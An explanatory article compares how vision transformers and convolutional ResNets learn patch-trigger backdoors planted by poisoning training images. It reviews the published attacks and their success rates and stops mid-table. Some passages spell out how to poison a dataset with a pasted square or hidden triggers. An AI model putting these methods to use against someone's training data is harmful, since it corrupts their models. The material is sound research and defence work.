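# Backdoors in vision transformers and convolutional networks: how each processes a patch trigger

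## Patch triggers, vision transformers and convolutional networks

A backdoor attack trains an image classifier to output a class chosen by the attacker whenever an image contains a pattern, also chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The model classifies all other images as it should. Attackers usually create the backdoor through data poisoning, which means tampering with some of the training images.

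Suppose a company collects photographs to train a classifier, and two of its classes are mountain bikes and iPods. An attacker with access to the collection takes a few hundred assorted photographs, pastes the same small white square into the lower right corner of each, and changes their labels to "iPod", the target class. The company trains its model as usual. The square is the only thing these photographs have in common, so training adjusts the model until a white square in the corner produces the answer "iPod". When the company tests the model on ordinary photographs, nothing looks wrong, because none of them contains the square. Later the attacker adds the square to a picture of a mountain bike, and the model classifies it as an iPod.

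Let x be the original image, Δ the trigger pattern, and m a mask that equals 1 where the trigger sits and 0 elsewhere. The triggered image is x ∘ (1 − m) + Δ ∘ m, where ∘ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For a patch trigger, m equals 1 only in a small area.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first demonstrated the attack in *BadNets*. They trained a traffic sign detector to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs when a sticker the size of a Post-it note was on the sign, and the detector made this mistake with a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office. Their attacker is either a firm that trains models for customers or someone who publishes pretrained models for others to adapt. This attacker can change the training procedure freely, as long as the finished model has the architecture the customer ordered and passes the customer's accuracy check. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks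 on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few images. Adding around 50 images to a face recognition dataset of about 600,000 was enough for the attack to work more than 90% of the time.

Work that compares architectures tends to assume an attacker closer to the weaker kind. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022), for example, assumes an attacker who can inject poisoned images but cannot change the architecture, the training settings or how the user runs the model. This restriction helps comparison because the attacker cannot tune the training to suit one architecture.

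### Measuring an attack

Three numbers describe most experiments. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger, and a competent attack keeps it close to that of a model without a backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of training images the attacker altered.

Some backdoor attacks aim to make the model assign images of every class to the target class. Others aim to redirect images from only one source class, and their success rate covers only that class. Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, used the single-source version and averaged over ten randomly chosen pairs of source and target. The poisoning rate also depends on which images are counted in the total. The same experiments used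 600 poisoned images per pair, which is about 0.05% of ImageNet, the standard collection of roughly 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, but nearly a third of the images that carry the target label, because each class has only about 1,280 photographs. Doan and colleagues worked with smaller datasets and poisoned up to 10% of the whole training set, so success rates from the two setups should not be ranked together.

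### The triggers that experimenters use

In later literature, "BadNets" refers to the simplest backdoor method, in which an attacker pastes a fixed pattern onto some training images and relabels them. The pattern may be a square, a small picture or even a single pixel. Anyone who looks through the poisoned images can spot the pattern, the wrong label, or both.

Blended triggers cover the whole image. Chen and colleagues mixed each photograph x with a second picture k, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, by computing α·k + (1 − α)·x. A small blend ratio α keeps the second picture faint. The success rate rises with α, so the attacker can use a low ratio in the training images, where someone might notice the trigger, and a higher one at test time.

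*Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced the reflection attack, ReFool, which adds a faint and sometimes blurred or doubled image of another scene, as if the picture had been taken through a window. The attacker uses many different reflections rather than one fixed pattern. The original version poisons only images from the target class and keeps their labels. Doan and colleagues relabeled their reflection images, which probably makes the backdoor easier to learn because the content of a relabeled image contradicts its label, leaving only the reflection to predict it.

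Nguyen and Tran (2021) used warping as the trigger in *WaNet*. They drew random displacements on a coarse grid, smoothed them into a gentle distortion of the full image, and applied the same distortion to every poisoned image. The change is hard to see because warping adds nothing new to the image. Human inspectors misjudged 28% of the images in a test, against about 7% when the trigger was a pasted patch. In the original attack, the attacker controls training and also trains the model on correctly labeled images with other warps, so that the model learns one particular distortion and not the pixel-level traces that any warp leaves. Blending, reflections and warping are all spread triggers, unlike the patch triggers of BadNets.

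Hidden-trigger attacks keep the trigger out of the training data altogether. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, started from a correctly labeled photograph t of the target class and a photograph of the source class with the trigger pasted on, s̃. They then searched for a poisoned image z that solves

minimize ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε,

where f(·) stands for the internal features that an already trained network computes. With ε = 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, no pixel moves far, and z still looks like an ordinary picture of the target class. Its features, however, resemble those of a triggered source image. A model fine-tuned on such pictures links those features to the target class, and the trigger itself, a 30 by 30 pixel pattern on a 224 by 224 image, first appears at test time.

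The method depends on the victim starting from a pretrained network. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that it fails on networks trained from scratch and presents a different hidden-trigger attack that works on them. A hidden-trigger result for a given architecture therefore partly reflects its pretrained features.

### An image's path through a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies a network design from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square image patches of side P. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a color image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches, in a grid of 14 by 14.

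Each image patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values. A learned linear map turns them into a vector, the token for that patch. The model adds a second learned vector to each token to mark the patch's position in the grid. Without this position information, a photograph with its patches scrambled would produce the same output as the original. The model also includes a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image, alongside the 196 patch tokens.

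The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the common size ViT-Base. Each layer has two steps. In the first, self-attention, each token takes a weighted average over all tokens, including itself, with weights that the layer computes from the current image. ViT-Base does this 12 times in parallel per layer, in units called heads. In the second step, a small network processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the existing token instead of overwriting it. Information from one corner of the image can reach a token at the opposite corner as early as the first layer. After the last layer, the classifier computes a score for every class from the class token alone.

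The position of a small trigger on the grid affects how many image patches it overlaps. A white square of 16 by 16 pixels is an aligned trigger if it lines up with the grid, and it then replaces exactly one image patch and leaves the other 195 untouched. If it is shifted eight pixels to the right and eight down, it covers a quarter of each of four image patches. The 30 by 30 trigger of Saha and colleagues overlaps between four and nine, depending on where it lands. *PASTA* (2026), which presents an attack on transformers, and other work on transformer backdoors use the term "patch-wise" for triggers the same size as an image patch.

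### The same image in a residual network

The convolutional networks in these comparisons are mostly ResNets, which He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small arrays of learned weights. At every position of a grid, the layer multiplies each filter's weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds strongly to a white corner does so wherever the corner appears in the image.

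The first layer of ResNet-50 applies 7 by 7 pixel filters at every second pixel, which turns a 224 by 224 image into a 112 by 112 grid. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each small neighborhood, reducing the grid to 56 by 56. Four groups of layers follow, on grids of 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells a side. Their spatial filters are 3 by 3, so a cell draws only on its immediate neighbors in the layer before. Those neighbors already combine information from their own surroundings, so a cell's receptive field, the region of the image that can influence it, grows with depth. Shortcut connections add each block's input to its output, much as in a transformer.

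At the end, the ResNet has a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. It averages the 49 cells with equal weight, whatever the image shows, and passes the result to a linear classifier. The class token in a vision transformer instead combines information from different regions using weights that depend on the image.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that every layer of a convolutional network has locality and the two-dimensional layout of images built in, whereas a vision transformer has to learn almost all spatial relations from data. As a result, their transformers fell a few percentage points short of comparable ResNets when trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, and caught up only after pretraining on 14 million to 300 million images. Backdoor experiments with transformers therefore often begin with a pretrained model, and any difference between two architectures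 may partly reflect how each was pretrained. Doan and colleagues reduced this problem by starting with models that were all pretrained on the same large dataset, ImageNet-21k.

### Designs in between

A vision transformer and a ResNet differ in how they move information between parts of the image and in how they condense it into one vector. Experimenters use four designs that mix these features to narrow down which difference matters.

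ResMLP (Touvron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2021) cuts the image into patches like a vision transformer but has no self-attention. A linear layer mixes the patches using weights that are fixed after training, so a given patch passes on information in the same proportions for every image. The model averages the patch vectors at the end, as a ResNet does, instead of using a class token.

CaiT keeps self-attention but handles the class token differently. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2021) argues that the weights of a standard vision transformer serve two conflicting purposes, guiding attention among the image patches and summarizing them for the classifier. In CaiT, the self-attention layers come first and process only the patch tokens. The class token enters in the last few layers, typically two, which update it and leave the patch tokens unchanged.

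PatchConvNet, or PatchConv, is a convolutional network that replaces the final average with a single attention layer. Its convolutions operate on a grid that stays at 14 by 14 cells throughout. In *Augmenting Convolutional networks with attention-based aggregation*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) wanted a convolutional network with a readable attention map, and this layer provides one weight per image patch.

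*LeViT* (Graham, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2021) is close to the reverse. Four small convolutional layers prepare the image, attention layers then work on a grid that shrinks from stage to stage, and the model averages the last grid without a class token. Graham and colleagues also observed that the two families already overlap, because the step that cuts an image into patches and maps them to tokens is a convolution with 16 by 16 filters that move 16 pixels at a time.

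Each of these designs changes more than one thing. If ResMLP resists an attack better than a standard vision transformer, the cause could be the missing attention, the missing class token, or both. Subramanya and colleagues therefore also built a closer control, a small vision transformer in which they replaced only the self-attention layers with ResMLP-style layers.

### Two separate questions

One architecture is easier to backdoor than another if, given the same trigger and poisoned images, it reaches a higher attack success rate while maintaining its clean accuracy. Doan and colleagues concluded that vision transformers are at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *You Are Catching My Attention*, found them more sensitive to patch-wise triggers in particular.

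The backdoor may also be organized differently inside the two kinds of model. Some early evidence on convolutional networks comes from the traffic sign detector of Gu and colleagues, in which three groups of units in the last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. A transformer might instead rely on attention, with the class token taking much of its content from the one token that holds the trigger. Two models could then have the same attack success rate, but a defense such as removing image patches at random might disable the backdoor in one and barely affect it in the other.

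## What the two architectures predict about a small trigger

A trigger aligned with the patch grid fills one of 196 image patches, about 0.5% of the image. To decide the prediction, this region has to supply a large part of the classification layer's input. Self-attention and convolution allow that in different ways, and simple arithmetic explains much of the difference.

### One token's share of the attention

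In each head of a self-attention layer, learned matrices turn every token into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of their length d, which is 64 in ViT-Base:

z_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

The softmax function converts these scores into weights, and the head outputs a weighted average of the values:

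α_ij = exp(z_ij) / Σ_m exp(z_im)

output_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

Suppose 195 image patch tokens have equal attention scores for the class token, and the trigger token's score is higher by s. Ignoring the class token's weight on itself, the trigger token receives e^s / (e^s + 195) of the total attention weight.

| Score advantage s | Weight of the trigger token |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 5 | 43% |
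| 8 | 94% |

The attention weights add up to 1, so any increase in the trigger token's weight reduces the total weight on the rest of the image. With a score advantage of about 5.3 or more, the trigger token outweighs the other 195 tokens combined.

The attention weight on the trigger depends on how the square aligns with the image patches. If a shifted square straddled four patches equally and each quarter had a quarter of the original score advantage of 5, the four tokens together would receive about 7% of the weight instead of 43%. Real scores may not divide evenly, and a model trained on the shifted square may learn to respond to the quarters.

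A large attention weight on the trigger token can change the prediction only if the token's value vector, which the weight multiplies, pushes the class token toward the target class. A trigger with a modest weight can still succeed if its value vector is large. The prediction also depends on the other heads, since ViT-Base has 144 across its 12 layers and each adds its output to what the class token already holds.

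### One cell's share of the average

Because a ResNet's final average gives each of the 49 cells a fixed weight of 1/49, a trigger can dominate only through large activations.

Because the classifier after the average is linear, averaging the cells and then scoring the classes gives the same result as scoring each cell and averaging the scores. Suppose the trigger affects one cell, and each of the other 48 favors the correct class over the target class by 10 points. The affected cell must then favor the target by more than 480 points to change the prediction. If the trigger affects nine cells, 45 points in each is enough. By the same rough calculation, a token with 94% of the attention could change the prediction by favoring the target by less than one point.

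Activations in a ResNet have no upper limit, so 480 points is possible, and training on poisoned images can strengthen the filters that respond to the trigger. The argument implies only that a convolutional backdoor needs either a very strong response or a response in many cells.

Two of the mixed designs help separate the effect of the final readout from that of the earlier layers. PatchConvNet ends with attention and LeViT ends with an average, so if the readout matters most, PatchConvNet should behave more like a vision transformer and LeViT more like a ResNet.

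### Fixed and input-dependent mixing

Convolutions and ResMLP's patch mixing apply the same trained weights to every image. ResMLP computes each output as y_i = Σ_j A_ij x_j. If the trained matrix A gives the lower right patch 2% of the weight in some output, that patch gets 2% whether it shows grass or a white square. Raising this weight to favor the trigger would also increase the corner's influence in every clean image. In self-attention, the corresponding weight α_ij depends on the image, so it can be small for grass and large for the square.

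Subramanya and colleagues suggest that this makes it difficult for a few trigger tokens to dominate a ResMLP. The contrast is limited, however, because both ResMLP and ResNet apply nonlinear functions between the mixing steps, which let some responses through and suppress others. The output of a ResNet filter tuned to the trigger can stay near zero on clean images and become large when the trigger appears. The whole network is then selective even though its filters are the same for every image, but it has to achieve this through the size of the activations.

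### How far a trigger's influence spreads

People often say that transformers relate distant regions and convolutional networks only nearby ones. This is true of a ResNet's early layers but not of its last. The theoretical receptive field, the width of the region that can influence a unit at all, is

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · Π_{i<l} s_i

where k_l is the filter width in layer l and s_i is the number of positions by which the filters of an earlier layer i move at each step. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time give a width of 7, the example in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021).

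In ResNet-50, each output of the first layer depends on a region of the image 7 pixels wide, and the pooling step widens this to 11. The filters on the grids of 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells a side then widen it to 35, 99, 291 and 483 pixels. Every cell in the final grid can therefore draw on every pixel of a 224 by 224 image. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) also lists 483 pixels for ResNet-50, and 1,507 for the deeper ResNet-152.

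Most of a unit's theoretical receptive field has little influence on its output. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much a unit's output changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Pixels in the middle of the field reach the unit along many more paths through the layers than pixels at the edge. In the simplest case, with filters two pixels wide and equal weights, the numbers of paths are binomial coefficients, so influence falls off roughly as a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows linearly. A ResNet that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes had a theoretical field of 505 pixels, but the region with noticeable influence was only about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after.

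If ResNet-50 also had an effective field about 150 pixels across, a trigger in the middle of the image would noticeably affect about 16 of the 49 final cells, and one in the corner only about four. A corner would then be a poor place for a trigger in an attack on a ResNet, although most backdoor experiments need the trigger to work in only one position. The estimate is rough because training changes the effective field. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025), on convolutional networks that simulate materials, describes the field as adapting to correlations in the training data.

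In a vision transformer, a trigger can reach every token in the first layer, but training determines whether it does. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured how far heads attend. In models trained on 300 million images, the lowest layers had both local and global heads, and the highest layers had only global ones. Large models trained only on ImageNet did not learn local heads in the lowest layers.

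Raghu and colleagues also compared what each layer adds to a token with what the shortcut connection carries forward. In the first half of ViT-Base, the class token changed little while the patch tokens took in much new content. In the second half, the pattern reversed. Even in the last layer, a patch token resembled its own part of the image more than other parts, whereas cells in a ResNet were much less specific to theirs. A trigger token could therefore keep its content through much of the network, and the class token could collect it mainly in the later layers.

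### Moving the trigger

A ResNet applies the same filters at every position, and its final average pooling discards location. One that has learned a trigger in one corner should therefore respond to it elsewhere, though the response can differ between the corners and the center.

The prediction for a vision transformer is less simple because attention can depend on both what a patch shows and where it is. Like a convolution, the map from image patch to token is the same across the grid, so a trigger aligned with the patch grid produces the same content vector c in any of the 196 positions, and only the added position vector p differs. Ignoring normalization, the first layer's attention score between tokens i and j is (c_i + p_i) M (c_j + p_j)ᵀ, where M combines the query and key matrices. Expanding this product gives one term for content alone, one for position alone and two that combine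 them, so the model can learn to attend to a white square anywhere, to the lower right corner whatever it shows, or to a white square in that corner.

Trained transformers do use position. *Teaching Matters* (2022) centered each attention map on its query token, then averaged the maps over 5,000 images. All the transformers it examined had heads that favored neighbors in a particular direction, which content alone would not explain.

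In a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, moving an aligned trigger by 16 pixels changes only its position vector, but moving it by one pixel changes the content of at least two tokens. A ResNet has no comparable boundary every 16 pixels.

### Missing and shuffled image patches

Experiments on models without backdoors test parts of this reasoning. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out randomly chosen image patches. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size from the DeiT family, whose training recipe works on ImageNet alone. With half the patches blacked out, DeiT-S still classified 70% of ImageNet images correctly, while ResNet-50 classified only 0.1% correctly. The larger DeiT-B still classified 37% correctly with 90% of the image blacked out.

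Naseer and colleagues also compared each model's final features for complete and damaged images. With half the image missing, the correlation between the two was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50. Attention maps showed that the later layers concentrated on the visible parts. This fits the formula, since attention shifts weight from low-scoring blank tokens to the others, while a ResNet keeps averaging in the cells that cover blank areas.

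The test also favored the transformer because the black squares followed its grid. Every remaining token started out intact, whereas many ResNet filters straddled an artificial edge. DeiT was also trained with heavier data augmentation. The 70-point gap therefore should not be attributed to attention alone.

DeiT also kept more accuracy than the convolutional networks when Naseer and colleagues shuffled pieces of the image. Its accuracy was highest when the pieces matched its own image patches, because the shuffle then changed only the order of the tokens. A transformer without position vectors still performed reasonably well and was more robust to shuffling. Training also affects accuracy on shuffled images. In *TransMix* (2021), a training method that mixes pairs of images raised average accuracy on shuffled images from 58.4% to 62.8% with the same DeiT-S architecture.

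These results are better evidence of how much clean accuracy a defense loses than of how strong an attack is. A defender who deletes half the image patches at random removes an aligned trigger half the time, and a transformer can still classify most clean images. The same deletion makes an ordinary ResNet useless as a classifier.

### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small region whose pixels an attacker optimizes to make an existing model fail. In a backdoor attack, the pattern is fixed and the model learns to respond to it. Adversarial patches can therefore show how much influence a small region may gain, but not whether poisoned training will produce that influence.

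Early results also favored transformers here. Naseer and colleagues found them more robust than convolutional networks to universal adversarial patches, which use one pattern for many images. But experiments with patches optimized for each image soon led to the opposite conclusion.

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) is one of the more careful comparisons of the two architectures. Gu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-small, and the models reached clean accuracies of 78.8% and 79.9%, respectively. They then altered image patches with either ordinary corruptions, such as noise, or adversarial optimization. The table gives the share of previously correct predictions that became wrong.

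| Altered image patches | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 96, corrupted | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| 160, corrupted | 22.1% | 43.4% |
| 1, adversarial | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| 2, adversarial | 95.4% | 59.3% |

The transformer was more robust to ordinary damage but about twice as easy to fool with a single adversarial patch. Gu, Tresp and Qin attribute both results to attention, which can give little weight to an uninformative patch but also too much to a harmful one. As evidence, they showed that smoothing attention, by dividing the scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax, made the transformers more robust with little loss of clean accuracy. In the worked example, T = 2 reduces the trigger's advantage from 5 to 2.5 and its weight from 43% to 6%.

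Other architectures fit the explanation too. MLP-Mixer, another patch-based model without attention, had a fooling rate of about 31%, close to ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks.

The stronger claim that the adversarial patch takes nearly all the attention has less support. Gu, Tresp and Qin measured each region's share of the gradient, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to the pixels there. The adversarial patch occupied 0.5% of the image and accounted for 2.2% of the total gradient in DeiT-small, compared with 0.55% in ResNet-50. Its share was clearly larger in DeiT-small, but still a small part of the total. However, gradients can understate attention, because a softmax that already gives one token almost all the weight barely changes when its inputs change slightly.

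The position results match the receptive-field estimate. Adversarial patches fooled ResNets more often near the center, even when the objects were in the corners, whereas DeiT was about equally vulnerable everywhere. Placing patches at random, which usually misaligned them with the grid, lowered the fooling rate for DeiT-small from 61.5% to 47.9%. Moving an existing adversarial patch removed most of its effect, but less so when the patch aligned with the grid again. On DeiT-small, the patch fooled the model 8.4% of the time after a 16-pixel shift, which restores alignment, and 0.3% after a one-pixel shift. On DeiT-tiny, the rates were about 29% and 2.5%. Gu, Tresp and Qin call the shifted patches highly effective, which seems too strong for DeiT-small.

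### Strength and concentration

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that which architecture is more robust depends on how strongly and how densely the attacker changes the pixels. When each pixel in one image patch could change by at most 8 on the 255-point scale, DeiT-S kept 67% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51%. With a limit of 128, DeiT-S fell to 15%, below ResNet-50 at 25%.

Density had a similar effect. When the attacker could alter 25 of the 256 pixels in one image patch, DeiT-S was more accurate than ResNet-50, at 69% against 57%. With about 200 altered pixels, it was less accurate, at 17% against 27%. When the attacker could scatter that many pixels over the whole image, ResNet-50 dropped to 0.4% and DeiT-S to 7%. A white square is dense and strong, so it falls in the range where transformers did worse, while faint blending is closer to the range where they did better.

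The evidence on weak changes is mixed. With the same limit of 8, Gu, Tresp and Qin found DeiT-small slightly easier to fool than ResNet-50 (4.1% against 2.9%). Fu and colleagues' results differ, possibly because they used publicly released models with different training recipes. Both comparisons agree on strong changes to a whole image patch, so that finding deserves more confidence.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, examined how one token can attract attention from almost all the others. In many trained attention heads, the queries form one cluster and the keys form another some distance away. Moving a single key toward the queries raises its attention score for nearly every token. This takes a smaller change when the query and key weights are large, as they become during training. In the first layer of ViT-Base, training raised the largest factor by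 which the combined query-key matrix can stretch a vector from 0.8 to 61.

Lovisotto and colleagues then optimized adversarial patches to raise these scores directly. Their patch filled one image patch in the upper left corner. An ordinary attack cut ViT-Base's accuracy from 85% to 3.1%, and adding the attention objective cut it to 0.1%. ResNet-50 kept 49% accuracy under the ordinary attack, although Lovisotto and colleagues point out that a patch in the center might have lowered its accuracy more. DeiT-B, which has essentially the same architecture as ViT-Base but was trained differently, kept 17% under the ordinary attack and 13% with the attention objective.

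Most of the damage did not require an explicit attack on attention. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention weights was typically about one-twentieth the size of the gradient through the values. An ordinary attack therefore works mainly by changing what the token contributes rather than how much weight it receives. They suspect the same imbalance can affect later stages of training. If it does, a model might learn a backdoor largely through value vectors and leave its attention maps looking fairly normal.

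### Predictions for backdoored models

The architectures and the clean-model results together suggest several tests.

- Any disadvantage of transformers should be greatest for dense, aligned patch triggers. It should shrink or reverse for faint spread triggers.
- A transformer trained on an aligned trigger should lose less of its attack success rate when the trigger moves by 16 pixels than by eight. A ResNet should show no such pattern, but its success rate may depend on the distance from the center.
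- If the backdoor works through attention, some heads should give the trigger token far more than 0.5% of the weight, probably in the later layers. Lowering only that token's scores should weaken the backdoor. If it works mainly through values, the attack could succeed without unusual attention maps.
- In a ResNet, limiting unusually large activations before the final average should weaken a small trigger.
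- Dropping or shuffling image patches should cost a transformer less clean accuracy than a ResNet. Whether it also disables the backdoor depends on how much of the trigger survives and whether the model needs the whole pattern.

Architecture alone does not predict which model will have the higher attack success rate, since both kinds can probably learn a white square almost perfectly with enough poisoned images. It also does not predict whether a transformer will tie the trigger to its position. If every poisoned image has the square in the lower right corner, "a square anywhere" and "a square in this corner" fit the training data equally well.

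The attack also depends on which parts of the model the victim trains. In their main comparison, Subramanya and colleagues froze the pretrained layers and trained only the final linear classifier on the poisoned data. The attention layers could not learn to favor the trigger, so the attack had to rely on the features those layers already extracted from it. Training the whole model removes this restriction.

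Training details can change robustness within a single architecture. Gu, Tresp and Qin trained ResNet-18 on small images and found that adversarial patches fooled it 51% of the time with one normalization technique and 71% with a second one added. This 20-point difference is two thirds as large as the gap between DeiT-small and ResNet-50 in their main comparison.

Even in a transformer, poisoning can work better when the changes are spread across an image. In *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peery added subtle patterns to DeiT's fine-tuning images so that the model would misclassify one chosen image, without any trigger at test time. Restricting the patterns to a few image patches reduced the success rate more than restricting the number of poisoned images did.

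## Poisoning experiments that compare attack success

Three studies attacked vision transformers and convolutional networks with the same kinds of poisoned images and compared how often the trigger worked. In all three, a pasted patch trigger worked more often on a standard vision transformer than on a ResNet, but the gap ranged from about one percentage point to 17. For triggers spread across the image, the studies contradict one another. Much of the variation in results comes from how the experiments were set up.

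| | Doan and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Subramanya and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Poisoned images | Under 10% | 10%, about 128,000 | 0.05%, 600 per class pair |
| Training on the poisoned data | Fine-tuning of a pretrained model | Fine-tuning for one epoch | Final linear layer only, ten epochs |
| Classes the trigger should redirect | All | All | One |

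### Small datasets, where nearly every attack works

Doan and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, GTSRB, with 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes. They fine-tuned two transformers, ViT and DeiT, and three convolutional networks: ResNet-18, VGG11 (an older design without shortcut connections) and BiT (a ResNet variant built for large-scale pretraining). With a BadNets square as the trigger, they measured these attack success rates:

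| Dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| GTSRB | 96.5% | 95.6% | 91.2% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98.0% | 95.8% | 88.6% | 96.2% | 96.9% |

With warping as the trigger, every model reached at least 98.3%.

ViT beat the best convolutional network on each dataset by 1.1 to 1.7 points, while DeiT scored below both ResNet-18 and BiT on Tiny ImageNet. These small margins are weak evidence of a difference in susceptibility, because all the scores are close to the maximum. A poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 means 5,000 poisoned images. If one architecture needed 100 poisoned images to learn a trigger and another needed 1,000, both would score close to 100% at that rate, and the scores would barely reflect the tenfold difference.

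The remaining differences could also come from chance variation between training runs. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses, reports that success rates often vary widely when experimenters repeat an attack with a different random selection of poisoned images. VGG11 may have scored only 88.6% because it learned less well in general. Its clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was also lower than ViT's, at 62% against 86%.

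The success rates also seem to include test images that already belonged to the target class. After Doan and colleagues filtered out the suspected poisoned images and retrained, the transformers still assigned about 10% of triggered CIFAR-10 images to the target class, which is that class's share of the test set. Counting these images narrows the gaps between models by about a tenth. The results are consistent with the cautious conclusion that transformers are at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks, but they don't support a ranking of the models.

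### Aligned squares and faint pictures on ImageNet

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the publicly released DeiT and ResNet models for one epoch. Their 128,000 poisoned images outnumbered the genuine photographs of the target class by about a hundred to one. The patch triggers were white squares at or near the top left corner of the image. The spread trigger was a Hello Kitty picture, blended in at a ratio of 0.02 or 0.04 during training and 0.2 at test time.

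| Trigger | DeiT-T | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-pixel square, aligned | 96.3% | 96.3% | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| 32-pixel square, aligned | 97.5% | 98.8% | 93.5% | 95.7% |
| 16-pixel square, shifted 8 pixels | 91.1% | 94.0% | 92.4% | 94.6% |
| Blended picture, ratio 0.02 | 21.2% | 21.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Blended picture, ratio 0.04 | 91.5% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

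With the aligned 16-pixel square, both DeiTs had attack success rates 2 to 5 points higher than the ResNets. The shifted square straddled four image patches. It was in the same position during training and testing, so this row shows how well a model can learn a misaligned trigger. Shifting the square erased the DeiTs' lead, lowering the success rate by 5.2 points for DeiT-T and 2.3 points for DeiT-S and raising it by less than a point for both ResNets.

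The effect is in the direction expected from the patch grid, but it is small compared with the variation between runs. ResNet-50's clean accuracy ranged from 72.9% to 75.2% across the three sizes of aligned square, although trigger size should hardly affect accuracy on images without a trigger. DeiT-T's clean accuracy fell by about three points in the run with the shifted square, so something other than alignment may have contributed to its lower attack success rate.

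The blended picture produced the largest gap in any of the three studies, with attack success more than 70 points lower on the transformers. The training images were blended at a ratio of 0.02, which changes no pixel by more than about 5 of 255 brightness levels. The DeiTs mostly failed to learn this trigger, even though the test images carried a version ten times as strong. Doubling the blend ratio in training closed most of the gap, so a DeiT can evidently detect a blended picture, but in this experiment it needed a stronger version in the training images.

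The attack at 0.02 also reduced the ResNets' clean accuracy, from 69.1% to 58.7% for ResNet-18 and from 76.1% to 69.2% for ResNet-50, while each DeiT lost less than a point. A ten-point drop could alert the victim to the attack. The loss also raises doubt about the 95% success rate. The poisoned images looked almost exactly like ordinary photographs, so the ResNets may have started to assign some images without a trigger to the target class. Yuan and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

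Their results at other poisoning rates suggest that the ranking is fragile. With the aligned white square, DeiT-T's attack success rate was 96.3% at a poisoning rate of 10%, 94.2% at 2%, and 0.02% at 1%. The attack failed at 1% even though 1% of ImageNet is about 12,800 images, ten times the number of genuine photographs in the target class. A trigger optimized to attract attention still worked at 0.2%. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a BadNets attack at 1% also failed on two small vision transformers, so the experimenters raised the rate to 10%.

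Yuan and colleagues give no such series for the ResNets. If a ResNet still learned the square at 1%, the same experiment at that rate would have made the transformer look almost immune. A single pass through the data may also be too short for a model to learn a small trigger. When *BackdoorBench* tracked training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet usually fitted poisoned images faster than clean ones, but it fitted BadNets images more slowly. The suggested cause is data augmentation, since random cropping and similar changes during training can damage a small patch.

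### A few hundred poisons and a frozen network

Subramanya and colleagues used only 600 poisoned images per class pair, which kept attack success below its ceiling. They tried a visible BadNets patch, Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack, and warping on seven architectures.

| Model | BadNets | Hidden trigger | Warping | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaiT | 68.7% | 81.6% | 29.3% | 59.9% |
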